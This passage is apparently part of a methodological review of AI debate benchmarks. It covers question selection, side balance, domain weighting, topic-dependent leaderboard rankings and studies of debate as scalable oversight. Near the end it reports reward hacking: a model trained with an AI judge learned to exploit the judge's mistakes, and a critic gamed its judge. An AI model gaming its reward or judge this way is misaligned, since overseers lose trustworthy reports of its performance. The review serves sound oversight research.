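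In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) also chose questions that people disagree on. Their benchmark has about 900 questions from ten datasets in seven categories, such as moral dilemmas, matters of taste and political controversies. Where they had enough individual human responses, they generally kept a question only if no more than 70% of people gave the same answer. Most of the datasets had no such responses, so the researchers relied on other signs of disagreement, such as a dataset's own label for unsolved problems.

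They then had language models debate these questions for three rounds, with one copy of a model on each side and a third as judge, which could declare a tie. On controversial questions, all five models took a side much more often as debate judges than when they answered the question directly. Claude 3.5 Haiku's share of neutral verdicts was 75 percentage points lower than its share of neutral answers, and GPT-4o's was 58 points lower.

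Radharapu and colleagues also mixed debaters and judges from different models. The share of ties depended almost entirely on the judge, from about 10% with Claude 3.5 Haiku to more than 60% with Llama 3.1 8B. For any given judge, changing the debaters changed the share by no more than seven percentage points. They take this as a sign that judges keep their initial stance whatever the debaters write. The tie rates alone don't establish that, because a judge could rarely declare a tie and still choose each side equally often. The experiment does show that selecting questions on which people disagree doesn't make an AI judge neutral, so an author who changes the judge has to measure side balance again.

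### Do models argue better for what they believe?

Debaters may themselves favor one side. Carro and colleagues tested in their 2025 tournament whether models are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe. They collected 300 questions, 250 of them moral or causal scenarios and the rest matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. To measure a model's belief, they asked each question five times, recorded the most common answer and checked whether it stayed the same when the question was reworded. They dropped every question on which any of the four models was inconsistent, which left 145.

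The four models were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates. The researchers then treated each model as two competitors, one arguing for its belief and one arguing against it, and fitted a separate rating for each. All four had higher ratings when they argued for their beliefs.

A comparison of individual arguments gave the opposite result. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it, without being told which was which. It more often chose the argument against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position it doesn't believe may take a model more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people. They doubt how far the comparison with people holds.

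Side imbalance could explain both results. One of the questions is whether a judge should take a large bribe to let a guilty defendant go. A model whose own answer is no has the easier side, and a model that must defend the bribe may lose however elaborate its arguments are. The verdicts fit this explanation. In simultaneous debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same answer to a question 84.5% of the time on average, regardless of who defended it, compared with about 60% for coin flips. If all the questions were equally uneven, 84.5% would correspond to a motion effect of about 1.7, which would require nearly twice as many motions. Keeping only questions where all four models had firm opinions may also have removed the most evenly balanced ones.

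A researcher can use the model of skill and motion effects to separate belief from imbalance. Suppose arguing for a belief adds $\beta$ to a debater's log-odds. If both models believe in the ban on selling location data, whoever defends it gains $m + \beta$, and swapping sides cannot separate the two terms. If only one believes in the ban, both argue for their beliefs in one debate and against them in the other, so $\beta$ cancels and only $m$ remains. The researcher can therefore compare how often the ban wins in the two kinds of pairing. If $m$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, equally skilled models will win with the ban 82% of the time when both believe in it and 73% when they disagree. If $\beta$ is zero, the figure will be 73% in both cases.

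To give reliable results, this design needs many motions on which the models under test disagree. Until somebody runs it, the evidence that models argue better for what they believe remains suggestive. The effect matters for a ranking mainly when its size differs between models. In the sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was almost level with o3 when each argued for its own beliefs, but well behind overall because it did much worse when arguing against them. A suite with many motions on which Claude has firm opinions could therefore rank it lower than a suite with few.

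### Balancing difficulty within each domain

Unequal difficulty can create false differences between domains, just as an uneven mix of question types can. If A is better than B by 0.4 on every subject, but all the health motions are balanced and all the trade motions have an effect of 2, A will win 59.9% of the health debates and 54.2% of the trade debates. If half the motions in each domain are balanced and half have an effect of 2, A will win 57.1% in both domains.

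To prevent this, an author can sort the candidate motions in each domain into difficulty bands and draw the same proportion from each band in every domain. Side balance and specialist knowledge need separate labels, because on a single "difficulty" scale the intellectual property motion and the Taiwan motion would get the same score even though they are hard for different reasons.

To estimate side balance, the author can run trial debates in which several models each debate a copy of themselves, then group motions into bands by the win rate of the side that wins more often. The bands should be wide because the estimates are rough. With 20 debates per motion, a side's win rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and even on a perfectly balanced motion, the side that wins more often will win about 59% of the debates on average. Reasonable bands might be below 65%, from 65%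 to 80%, and above 80%, with few or no motions from the last. For specialist knowledge, two people can separately rate whether an ordinary newspaper reader could follow the debate without a briefing.

Giving every topic the same proportion of motions in each band of difficulty or balance distorts the natural mix if disputes about trade really are more technical or more one-sided than disputes about health. An author who wants a representative suite should keep that mix and report win rates for each band.

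Those rates are unreliable when bands are small. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) gives an example from questions with known answers.

The paper reports that on 300 questions that require linking several facts, debate among copies of Llama 3.1 8B beat a simple vote of three answers by 3.4 percentage points overall and by 13 points on questions that link three facts. Another result, for a band of questions defined by how much the three votes disagreed, depends on only two cases in which debate did harm. The paper calls that result exploratory and says that replicating the size of the effect would take at least 1,000 questions.

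In that study, the bands based on the number of linked facts depend on the question, while those based on disagreement among the votes depend on the model under test. A model whose votes split is more likely to be wrong, which leaves debate more room to help. Bands based on disagreement can therefore be useful for deciding when a particular model should use debate, but they are risky for comparing models.

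In an invented example, two equally good models, A and B, each debate the same opponent once on each of 100 balanced motions and win about 50. If an author labels the motions that A lost as "hard", A's win rate on them is 0% by definition, while B's is about 50%, because B's results were independent of A's. The author would wrongly report that B is far better on hard motions, and that A is far better on the "easy" ones, where A scores 100% and B about 50%. If A debated the "hard" motions again, its win rate would rise to about 50% without any change in the model.

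The bands should therefore come from human ratings or from models outside the comparison, and the author should fix them before the main debates begin. Older models are the obvious choice, though a motion that was one-sided for them may not be for their successors. If no suitable outside models exist, the author can run two sets of debates with the models under test, one to form the bands and the other to calculate the win rates.

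## How uneven coverage distorts an overall win rate

Balancing difficulty makes win rates in different domains comparable, but a model's overall win rate also depends on how many motions each domain holds. Suppose a suite has $K$ domains and a model's win rate in domain $i$ is $x_i$. Any overall win rate then has the form

$$\sum_i W_i x_i,$$

where the weights $W_i$ add up to 1. In the pooled win rate, which averages over all motions, a domain's weight is its share of the motions. In the equal-weight win rate, which averages the domain win rates, every weight is $1/K$. Researchers who report the pooled rate may not think of themselves as choosing weights, but they have accepted whatever weights the motion writers happened to produce.

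### Pooled and equal-weight win rates

The LLM Debate Benchmark shows how much the two rates can differ. The four largest of its ten themes hold about 70% of its 683 topics. Suppose a model wins 55% of its matchups in each of those four themes and 40% in each of the other six.

| | Win rate | Weight in the pooled rate | Weight in the equal-weight rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four largest themes | 55% | 70% | 40% |
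| Six other themes | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Overall win rate | | 50.5% | 46% |

The pooled rate corresponds to a 3-point lead over the model's opponents on the rating scale, and the equal-weight rate corresponds to a 28-point deficit. The model breaks even when the four large themes carry two thirds of the weight, so its pooled rate would have fallen below 50% if those themes had made up 65% of the topics instead of 70%.

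The 4.5-point gap between the two rates is the 30 percentage points of weight that shift, multiplied by the 15-point difference in win rates. Uneven coverage distorts the overall win rate only when the model's win rate varies by theme, and an author can't know whether it does before running the debates.

Whether 50.5% is distorted depends on which mix of disputes the reader cares about. It is correct for the mix that this benchmark happens to contain. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) distinguishes target shares, which define what a study estimates, from sampling shares, which determine where it collects its data. The pooled win rate uses the sampling shares as if they were the target shares.

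### A reversal from different mixes

In the example above, the model's opponents debated the same motions, but the distortion can be much worse when models debate different mixes of motions. Suppose X and Y never debate each other, but each debates Z on 100 motions about health and trade.

| Model | Health | Trade | Pooled win rate | Equal-weight win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% of 80 motions | 40% of 20 motions | 64% | 55% |
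| Y | 75% of 20 motions | 45% of 80 motions | 51% | 60% |

Y does better than X on both health and trade motions, yet X's pooled win rate is 13 points higher because Z is easier to beat on health and X had four times as many health motions as Y. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Converting the results to ratings doesn't remove the distortion. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled results puts X about 100 points above Z and Y about 7 points above Z, so it predicts that X would beat Y in 63% of debates. The same model fitted to each domain separately predicts that X would beat Y in about 44% of debates on health and 45% on trade.

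Some tests that look alike have different mixes of subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) classified the questions in 54 benchmarks by subject and found that the English version of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, consists mostly of questions on the humanities and social sciences, whereas 76.1% of the questions in its Korean counterpart are on science and technology. A model that scores lower on the Korean test may be worse at Korean or worse at science. A debate suite with separately written English and Korean motions could have the same problem.

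### What random assignment solves

Random assignment prevents this reversal, except by chance, as long as every pair of models draws its motions from the same pool in the same way. If X and Y each draw 100 motions from a pool that is half health and half trade, their shares of health motions will typically differ by about 7 percentage points. Since both models do 30 points better on health, this shifts the comparison by about 2 points, which the ordinary standard error already accounts for. Drawing a fixed number of motions from each domain for every pair removes this chance difference without requiring more debates.

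Chat leaderboards get much of this protection from their design. On Arena, users write their prompts before they know which models will answer, so they can't choose easier topics for a particular model. But users' interests change over time, and a model that joins in June isn't tested on the prompts from April. A debate benchmark has the same problem if its author adds motions between generations of models.

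Random assignment also fails if debates go missing for reasons connected with the motion. For example, if a model refuses to defend one side of a motion on abortion and the researcher drops that matchup, the model's remaining motions are no longer a random draw. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) deals with a similar loss in a test that rewrites prompts in many personal styles. Some rewrites fail, and the failures vary with the difficulty of the question. The paper sorts the prompts into ten groups by difficulty and gives each group the weight it had in the original set. A debate researcher could weight domains the same way, though that would not correct for a model that refuses only the hardest motions within a domain.

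Even a perfectly random draw of motions preserves the pool's topic weights. If 70% of the pool comes from four themes, roughly 70% of each model's motions will too, and the ranking will still reflect performance on that mix.

Another weakness of Bradley-Terry ratings is that, when models' strengths vary by topic, the scores depend on which models meet most often. In the nine-motion example from the section on targets, A and B tie for first place if all pairs meet equally often. With the same proportions of wins, A comes first if A and B debate twice as often as the other pairs, and B comes first if B and C do.

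Leaderboards often choose pairs unevenly, because a debate between two closely ranked models is more informative than a mismatch. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) therefore defines the Bradley-Terry scores for a fixed population of prompts and pairs, and corrects for how the pairs were chosen. A simple correction weights each result by the inverse of how often its pair met. In the nine-motion example, this restores the tie between A and B.

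### Topic shifts on a chat leaderboard

Uneven coverage distorts an overall win rate only if models' relative strengths vary by topic. The best evidence on this comes from chat leaderboards, where people compare two answers to a prompt, and it applies to AI debate only by analogy.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes that Arena gathered on 53 models over about three months in 2025. They first had GPT-5 mini write a short English description of each prompt's topic, then embedded the descriptions and clustered them into 400 narrow topics. Describing the topic first kept the clusters from forming around shared wording, and should do the same for motions. GPT-5.2 then proposed broader categories, which the researchers revised by hand, moving 13% of the clusters. The final hierarchy had eight broad categories, 53 middle ones and the 400 narrow topics.

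About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. More than 1,000 were bare greetings such as "hi there". Most models reply to these in much the same way, yet users still picked a winner 79% of the time. The question of how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry" came up 205 times with small changes in wording, because users like to test models with it.

Those 205 prompts are only 0.15% of the total, so they can hardly affect an overall win rate. If they formed their own topic, weighting all 400 topics equally would raise their share to 0.25%. Authors should therefore deal with near-duplicates before weighting categories.

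Jung and colleagues ranked the models within each of the 53 middle categories and compared each ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was 0.76 for simple factual queries, 0.70 for the visible parts of websites, and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Minimax-m1 rose from 19th overall to first in mathematics, where it had 138 wins and 30 losses.

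Some of these shifts are probably noise. A category with few votes will produce a somewhat different ranking even if topic makes no difference, and the researchers picked the largest deviations from hundreds of model and category combinations. They smoothed the win rates from small samples, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. However, the result for minimax-m1 is too large to be chance, because it is more than eight standard errors from the model's record on other topics.

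The 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes were the closest to debate motions. On these, one version of the model Kimi K2 ranked 16 places lower than it did overall. The sample was small, and the task differed from debate, since about 93% of the models' answers presented several viewpoints and a debater has to defend one.

Jung and colleagues also found that votes measured different things in different categories. They looked at 2,143 mathematical comparisons where two AI judges agreed on which answers were correct. When only one answer was correct, users chose it 74% of the time. When both were correct, users still picked a winner 56% of the time, apparently because of style. An overall win rate would be equally hard to interpret if a debate judge followed the evidence on trade but voted for the better speaker on religion.

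### Which shifts exceed chance

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) uses the same Arena data but puts 95% intervals around the ranks. It fits a Bradley-Terry model in which a language model's strength depends on ten tags attached to each prompt. The table gives the estimated ranks of four of the paper's ten language models on prompts with a single tag.

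| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Real world | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 1 (1–4) | 3 (1–7) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1–1) | 9 (4–10) | 2 (1–7) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 2 (1–6) | 1 (1–7) |
| Amazon Nova | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10–10) | 8 (2–10) | 7 (4–10) | 9 (7–10) |

Qwen-Max appears to beat Grok-4 on code and lose to it on creativity, but their intervals overlap in both categories. In maths, three of the four models could rank anywhere from first to seventh. The clearest reversal appears when several tags are combined. On complex coding prompts, Grok-4 ranked last (interval 10–10) and Qwen-Max second (1–3). On creative prompts, Grok-4 ranked first (1–1) and Qwen-Max ninth (4–10). Models' relative strengths therefore depend on the topic, but a leaderboard that prints ranks by category without intervals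 will show many reversals that aren't real.

Tests with fixed answers also give mixed evidence on whether rankings depend on topic. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compared 15 open-weight models and found that 29.5% of pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports, though many of those pairs may have been nearly level to begin with. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) found that choosing the top 50 of 1,000 models by overall score leaves out about 22% of the models that would be chosen on science and technology questions alone. But when they replaced the science and technology questions with random sets of the same size, 14.4% were still left out, so most of the change came from having fewer questions. They estimate a correlation of 0.965 between the models' abilities on science and on other subjects.

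Changing the weight of each subject does not always change the ranking. Hait scored 15 models on MMLU's 57 subjects with equal weights, with weights proportional to the number of questions, and with double weight for 23 scientific subjects. All three methods gave the same ranking. The leading model's score varied from 77.6% to 79.7%, but it was always about 10 points ahead of the second. Reweighting can't reorder models that far apart unless their strengths differ greatly by subject.

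Model rankings in debates may or may not vary by topic. One reason for them to vary on Arena is that the people who vote on programming answers may differ from those who vote on poems, but the same judges can read debates in every domain. Models would still differ in what they know about each subject, and the strongest models are often close enough for small differences to change their order.

### What a single ranking hides

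In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They found that most of the votes cancel out because another user voted the opposite way on the same pair of models. The abstract gives the share as nearly two-thirds, but the text gives 72.28%. They conclude that a single ranking averages over groups of users with conflicting preferences.

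Cancelled votes are weak evidence of conflicting groups. If one model beats another by 64 votes to 36, the 36 losing votes offset 36 of the winning ones, so 72% of the votes cancel. That would happen even if every user had the same 64% chance of preferring the better model on every topic. The paper also gives the first-ranked model a 53% chance of beating the fiftieth, which is 50 points behind, but the chance is 57% on the base-10 scale it describes.

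Their rankings fitted separately to each language predicted the votes in that language much better than the overall ranking did, while rankings fitted to kinds of task, such as coding or creative writing, were hardly better. Part of the advantage for languages may come from overfitting, since some groups had as few as 50 votes and the researchers tested each ranking on the votes used to fit it. The weak result for tasks is harder to attribute to overfitting, and it suggests that task categories can reorder closely matched models, as Jung and colleagues found, without making individual votes much more predictable. These results are also a reason to treat language as a category with its own weights when a debate suite runs in several languages.

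Moondra and colleagues propose publishing a few rankings instead of one. Five rankings covered more than 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote counts as covered if any of the five predicts its winner with enough confidence. This test is easy to pass, because a ranking with wide gaps between models, together with its exact reverse, would cover every vote without explaining any of them.

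*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that pairwise results can hide how many users like a model best. In its example, 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. A second population has the same pairwise results, but every user's favourite is a, b or c. Bradley-Terry ratings can't distinguish the two populations and rank f last in both, even though f is the favourite of 40% of users in the first.

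In a suite where 60% of motions are about technology and 40% about religion, model f could be the best debater on every religious motion and still finish last overall. A table of results by domain would show this, but a longer leaderboard wouldn't.

Under a test suggested by Haghtalab and colleagues, a ranking's top $k$ places pass if no model outside them is preferred to all $k$ by more than $1/k$ of users. The first population fails for $k = 3$, because 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c. In simulations based on Arena's 20 largest prompt categories, the Bradley-Terry ranking failed for $k = 4$ and $k = 5$ when users within a category had very similar preferences, but passed for every $k$ tested when their preferences varied widely. The researchers' own ranking method passed throughout, but it requires several well-chosen comparisons from each user. In a debate benchmark, motions take the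 place of users, and the researcher can get these comparisons by running any pair of models on a motion.

First place in a ranking can depend on very few results, so a change of leader isn't always a sign of a topic effect. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports that removing five carefully chosen votes out of 57,477 changed the leading model on an Arena dataset. Removing votes at random barely affected the overall order. Changing the mix of topics in a suite is less targeted than choosing individual votes, but it affects far more results, so it could easily erase a narrow lead.

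### Choosing the weights

The most direct remedy is to run every pair of models on every motion. This rules out the reversal between X and Y and makes ratings independent of the schedule. However, ten models form 45 pairs, and having each pair debate 683 motions twice, with the sides swapped, would take 61,470 debates. Giving every pair the same random selection of motions from each domain would take fewer. With either method, evaluators still have to decide how much each domain should count.

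Equal weights, like equal numbers of motions, are a reasonable default because they don't require population shares. They stop a domain from dominating just because motions on it were easy to write. But the overall win rate still depends on how motions are divided into domains. In the theme example, splitting the largest theme in two would raise the equal-weight win rate from 46% to 46.8% with no new debates. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) reports, from its analysis of MMLU, that large differences in difficulty between subjects make fair weights hard to choose. In debates, lopsided motions pull win rates towards 50%, so a domain full of them has less influence on a ranking than its weight suggests.

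Reweighting to a stated population is better when a reader has a real use in mind. If domain $i$ has $n_i$ of the suite's $n$ motions and should have a share $W_i$, each of its motions counts

$$\frac{W_i}{n_i/n}$$

times. Take a suite with 25 motions each on health, crime, trade and religion, and the newspaper whose letters were 60% about health and 2% about religion. To represent the letters, each health motion counts 2.4 times and each religious motion 0.08 times. This takes no new debates, and different readers can apply their own weights to the same results.

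Reweighting can't correct for a domain with no motions, because there is no win rate to weight. It also assumes that the motions within a domain resemble that domain's disputes in the population. If all 25 health motions are about sugar taxes, giving health more weight only increases the effect of the sugar tax debates on the overall win rate.

Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets readers choose and weight the categories, and watched ten practitioners use it to pick a model for a particular purpose. Several found that a broad category they had selected contained topics irrelevant to their work. One ignored a 100% win rate because it came from so few votes, and another added related categories to get a larger sample. The researchers warn that users may build narrow or biased evaluations. A company advertising a model could also search for weights that rank its model first. Benchmark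 designers should therefore fix the weights before the debates begin, even if readers can change them later.

Authors should report results by category alongside any overall win rate, with the number of motions and the standard error for each category. These results show whether the choice of weights affects which model leads. In the reversal example, Y leads by 5 points in both domains, so it leads overall under any weights applied equally to both models. If each model leads in a different domain, authors can report the weights at which the two models' overall win rates are equal, like the two-thirds share in the theme example. Readers can then judge which model leads under their own mix of motions.

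### The noise in equal weights

Equal weights make the overall result less precise. For the benchmark's 683 motions, the formula for weighted win rates from the section on targets gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points for the pooled win rate and 2.8 for the equal-weight rate. The equal-weight rate is therefore about as precise as a pooled rate from 320 motions, less than half of the benchmark's total.

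Most of the loss comes from small themes. The theme with seven motions supplies 45% of the variance, the square of the standard error. If one of its matchups changes from a loss to a win, the equal-weight win rate rises by 1.4 points and the pooled rate by 0.15. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, warns of a similar effect in its categories, where one more correct answer adds 10 points to the score of a group with ten items but only about 0.21 to that of a group with 484. The paper notes that these steps don't measure statistical uncertainty. For a seven-motion theme, the standard error is about 19 points, which is larger than one step.

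For a reader who wants every theme to count equally, the equal-weight rate is the better one to report, even though it is less precise. In the theme example, the pooled rate differs from it by 4.5 points, and adding more debates in the same proportions would not close that gap. As an estimate of the equal-weight rate, the pooled rate has a typical total error of $\sqrt{4.5^2 + 1.9^2}$, or 4.9 points, compared with 2.8 for the equal-weight rate. The pooled rate would be the better estimate only if the true gap between the two were less than about 2 points.

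Reducing the noise also takes little work. Adding 18 motions to the smallest theme, for a total of 25, would lower the standard error of the equal-weight rate from 2.8 to 2.3 points. The same 18 motions would hardly change the pooled rate's error. If the author can't find suitable motions, they can merge the theme with a related one, as long as they do so before anyone has seen the results.

With these errors, neither overall win rate in the theme example differs reliably from 50%. The 95% interval is about 47% to 54% for the pooled rate and 41% to 51% for the equal-weight rate. The most reliable result in the example is the 15-point difference between the four large themes and the six others, which has a standard error of only about 4 points. Neither overall rate shows this difference.

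## How topic choice affects findings about debate as oversight

The choice of questions can change whether debate looks useful for overseeing AI, just as the mix of topics can change which model leads a ranking. Oversight experiments use questions with known answers and compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with a baseline. One baseline is the same judge's accuracy without help. Another, which is easier to beat, is the judge's accuracy after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In most studies, that answer is wrong about half the time.

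### Early results from hidden texts and open questions

The 2024 studies used models that are now several generations old, but they set the pattern that later work tested. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran debates on reading comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could quote passages to the judge, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 54% after consultancy and 48% without help. Human judges were right 88%, 78% and 60% of the time, respectively.

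These are large gains, but the 953 judgments in the main human test covered only 47 questions, all about one genre of fiction. Khan and colleagues say their evidence comes from one domain, and warn that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks hid a text from the judge. The other six hid nothing and covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, school mathematics, formal logic, graduate-level science and questions with images. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. On the hidden-text tasks, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than alone. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, only one of four judges did significantly better with debate, and two did worse.

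The kind of question also affected how debates failed. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 about formal logic, the judge made a logical error, often after the debater with the right answer had pointed out the flaw. In six of the 12 about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the debater with the wrong answer exploited the ambiguity. A better judge might avoid the logical errors, but the ambiguous questions need rewriting.

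### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They selected 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles, and recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged several claims before and after a debate or consultancy session in which GPT-4o could cite reference sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions.

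Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), so the study doesn't establish that debate works better for one group than the other.

The study's statistical models account for differences in accuracy between people, but not for differences in difficulty between claims. Each claim was debated nearly four times on average, so the results are more reliable for these 121 claims than for COVID-19 claims in general. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges, so the results for human judges cover only COVID-19.

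### Ten technologies and 507 human judgments

In their 2026 study of human and AI judges, Carro and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that most people know little about. The ten topics are supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs, nuclear fusion, quantum computers, civilian spaceflight, mirror molecules (mirror images of the molecules found in living things), lab-grown embryo models, exascale supercomputers, images of black holes, and planets around other stars. Each topic has ten subtopics, which supply the study's 100 pairs of statements. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded early research into them and then gave up.

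People chose between the two statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Carro and colleagues report 507 human judgments from five experiments, and their tables break down 493 of them:

| What people did | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered about another subtopic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
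| Questioned a single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate before discussing it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The study's main result comes from the 92 people in the first row. Nineteen of them switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. They improved, but the 95% interval for their final accuracy is about 48% to 68%, so they may have done no better than chance.

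People in the last two rows read the same kind of debate, and the table shows their accuracy before any discussion. Combining them with the first row gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This 10-point gain (standard error about 3) is probably a better guide than the 16-point gain in the main result. Discussion afterwards made little difference. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% for people who talked with each other and from 54.3% to 57.1% for people who talked with models. The researchers later used the same answers to form groups of three, whose majority votes rose in accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%.

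Of eight model judges given no instructions about what to believe, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed, and Gemini 3 Flash gained three points, which was not statistically significant. All three small open models got worse, including Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When instructed to start from a true or a false belief, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly.

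### What ten topics can support

The test behind the main human result treats each person as a separate observation, so it supports the claim that other people would also improve on these ten topics. It does not show whether people would improve on ten different topics, which depends on how much the benefit of debate varies from topic to topic.

If the true gain doesn't vary between topics, the standard error of the measured 16-point gain is 4.9 points. If the true gain has a standard deviation of 15 points between topics, the design effect with about nine people per topic raises the standard error to 6.7 points. The 95% interval for the gain, after allowing for the small number of topics, then runs from about 1 to 31 points. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval would include zero. The experiment also can't show which topics suit debate, because with nine people the standard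 error of the gain for a single topic is about 16 points.

Only one of the human experiments was analysed with its topics treated as a sample. It tested whether reading about one subtopic helped people with another, such as the crash of a supersonic plane in 2000. After the debate, 58.4% were right, but resampling whole topics gives an interval of 49% to 67%, which includes chance.

Carro and colleagues defend using ordinary significance tests for single model judges, arguing that a judge's results on the same topic were almost uncorrelated (0.04 or less). But each model made about 20 judgments per topic, and with groups that large, even a correlation of 0.04 makes the standard error a third larger. That could change whether a borderline result such as GPT-5.2's (p = 0.044) is significant.

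All ten topics also share a pattern that adding judges can't correct. The true general position is that people have achieved something or are making progress towards it, and the false one denies this. Debaters had to argue in line with these positions, so the debater defending the true one could usually point to a real aircraft, image or machine. A set of topics that included overhyped technologies would show whether debate also helps people reject a false claim of success. Carro and colleagues say they selected the topics at random, but they don't describe a larger list that they drew from. No subject experts checked the statements.

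### Code, logic and mathematics

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published mostly negative results on problems that a computer can mark. They tested two pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. They hid nothing from the judge. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and won in one. Showing the judge the proposed answers without any speeches worked as well or better in nearly every condition.

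Debate did the most harm when both debaters were wrong. On such programming problems, the judge, GPT-5-nano, was right 62% of the time after hearing two separate advisers, but only 11% of the time after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when two confident debaters answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that one of them must be right.

In May, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported better results with another format, in which one model proposes a solution and a critic is free to agree or disagree with it. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 harder ARC-AGI puzzles. It scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

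| Subject | Debater | Judge | Gain over consultancy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

Differences between the models, rather than between the subjects, may explain why both logic pairs gained and only one of the three code pairs did. No pair of models was tested on both subjects, and the logic pairs are more capable. The three code pairs differ by as much as 14 points on the same kind of problem. A simpler prompt for the judge also halved the largest code gain to 7.3 points.

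Elasky and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the models behaved. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. The judges that gained nothing mostly summarised what the critic had written. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs of models, but it fits the data better than an explanation based on subject.

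Findings can also conflict within one subject. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model on competition-style mathematics. When the model trained with a judge but no critic, it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Wells and colleagues used a similar set-up, also in mathematics, but their critic learned to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues attribute part of this difference to Wells and colleagues' easier problems, which the model in that study had nearly mastered before training. Length limits also mattered, since in early trials without a word limit the critic won almost every debate by writing at length.

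### Starting accuracy can reverse the result

Differences between topics are hard to interpret partly because judges start with different amounts of knowledge. Suppose a judge is right on a share $p$ of questions before the debates. If debates correct a share $c$ of the wrong answers and spoil a share $l$ of the right ones, accuracy changes by

$$(1-p)\,c - p\,l.$$

A judge who starts with many right answers has few errors to correct and much to lose. The counts that Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues report make it possible to work out both shares:

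| Judge and topic | Right before | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, technologies | 41.3% | 35.2% | 10.5% | +16.3 |
| People with mainstream views, COVID-19 | 64.2% | 43.4% | 13.4% | +6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, technologies | 85.3% | 17.9% | 10.5% | −6.3 |

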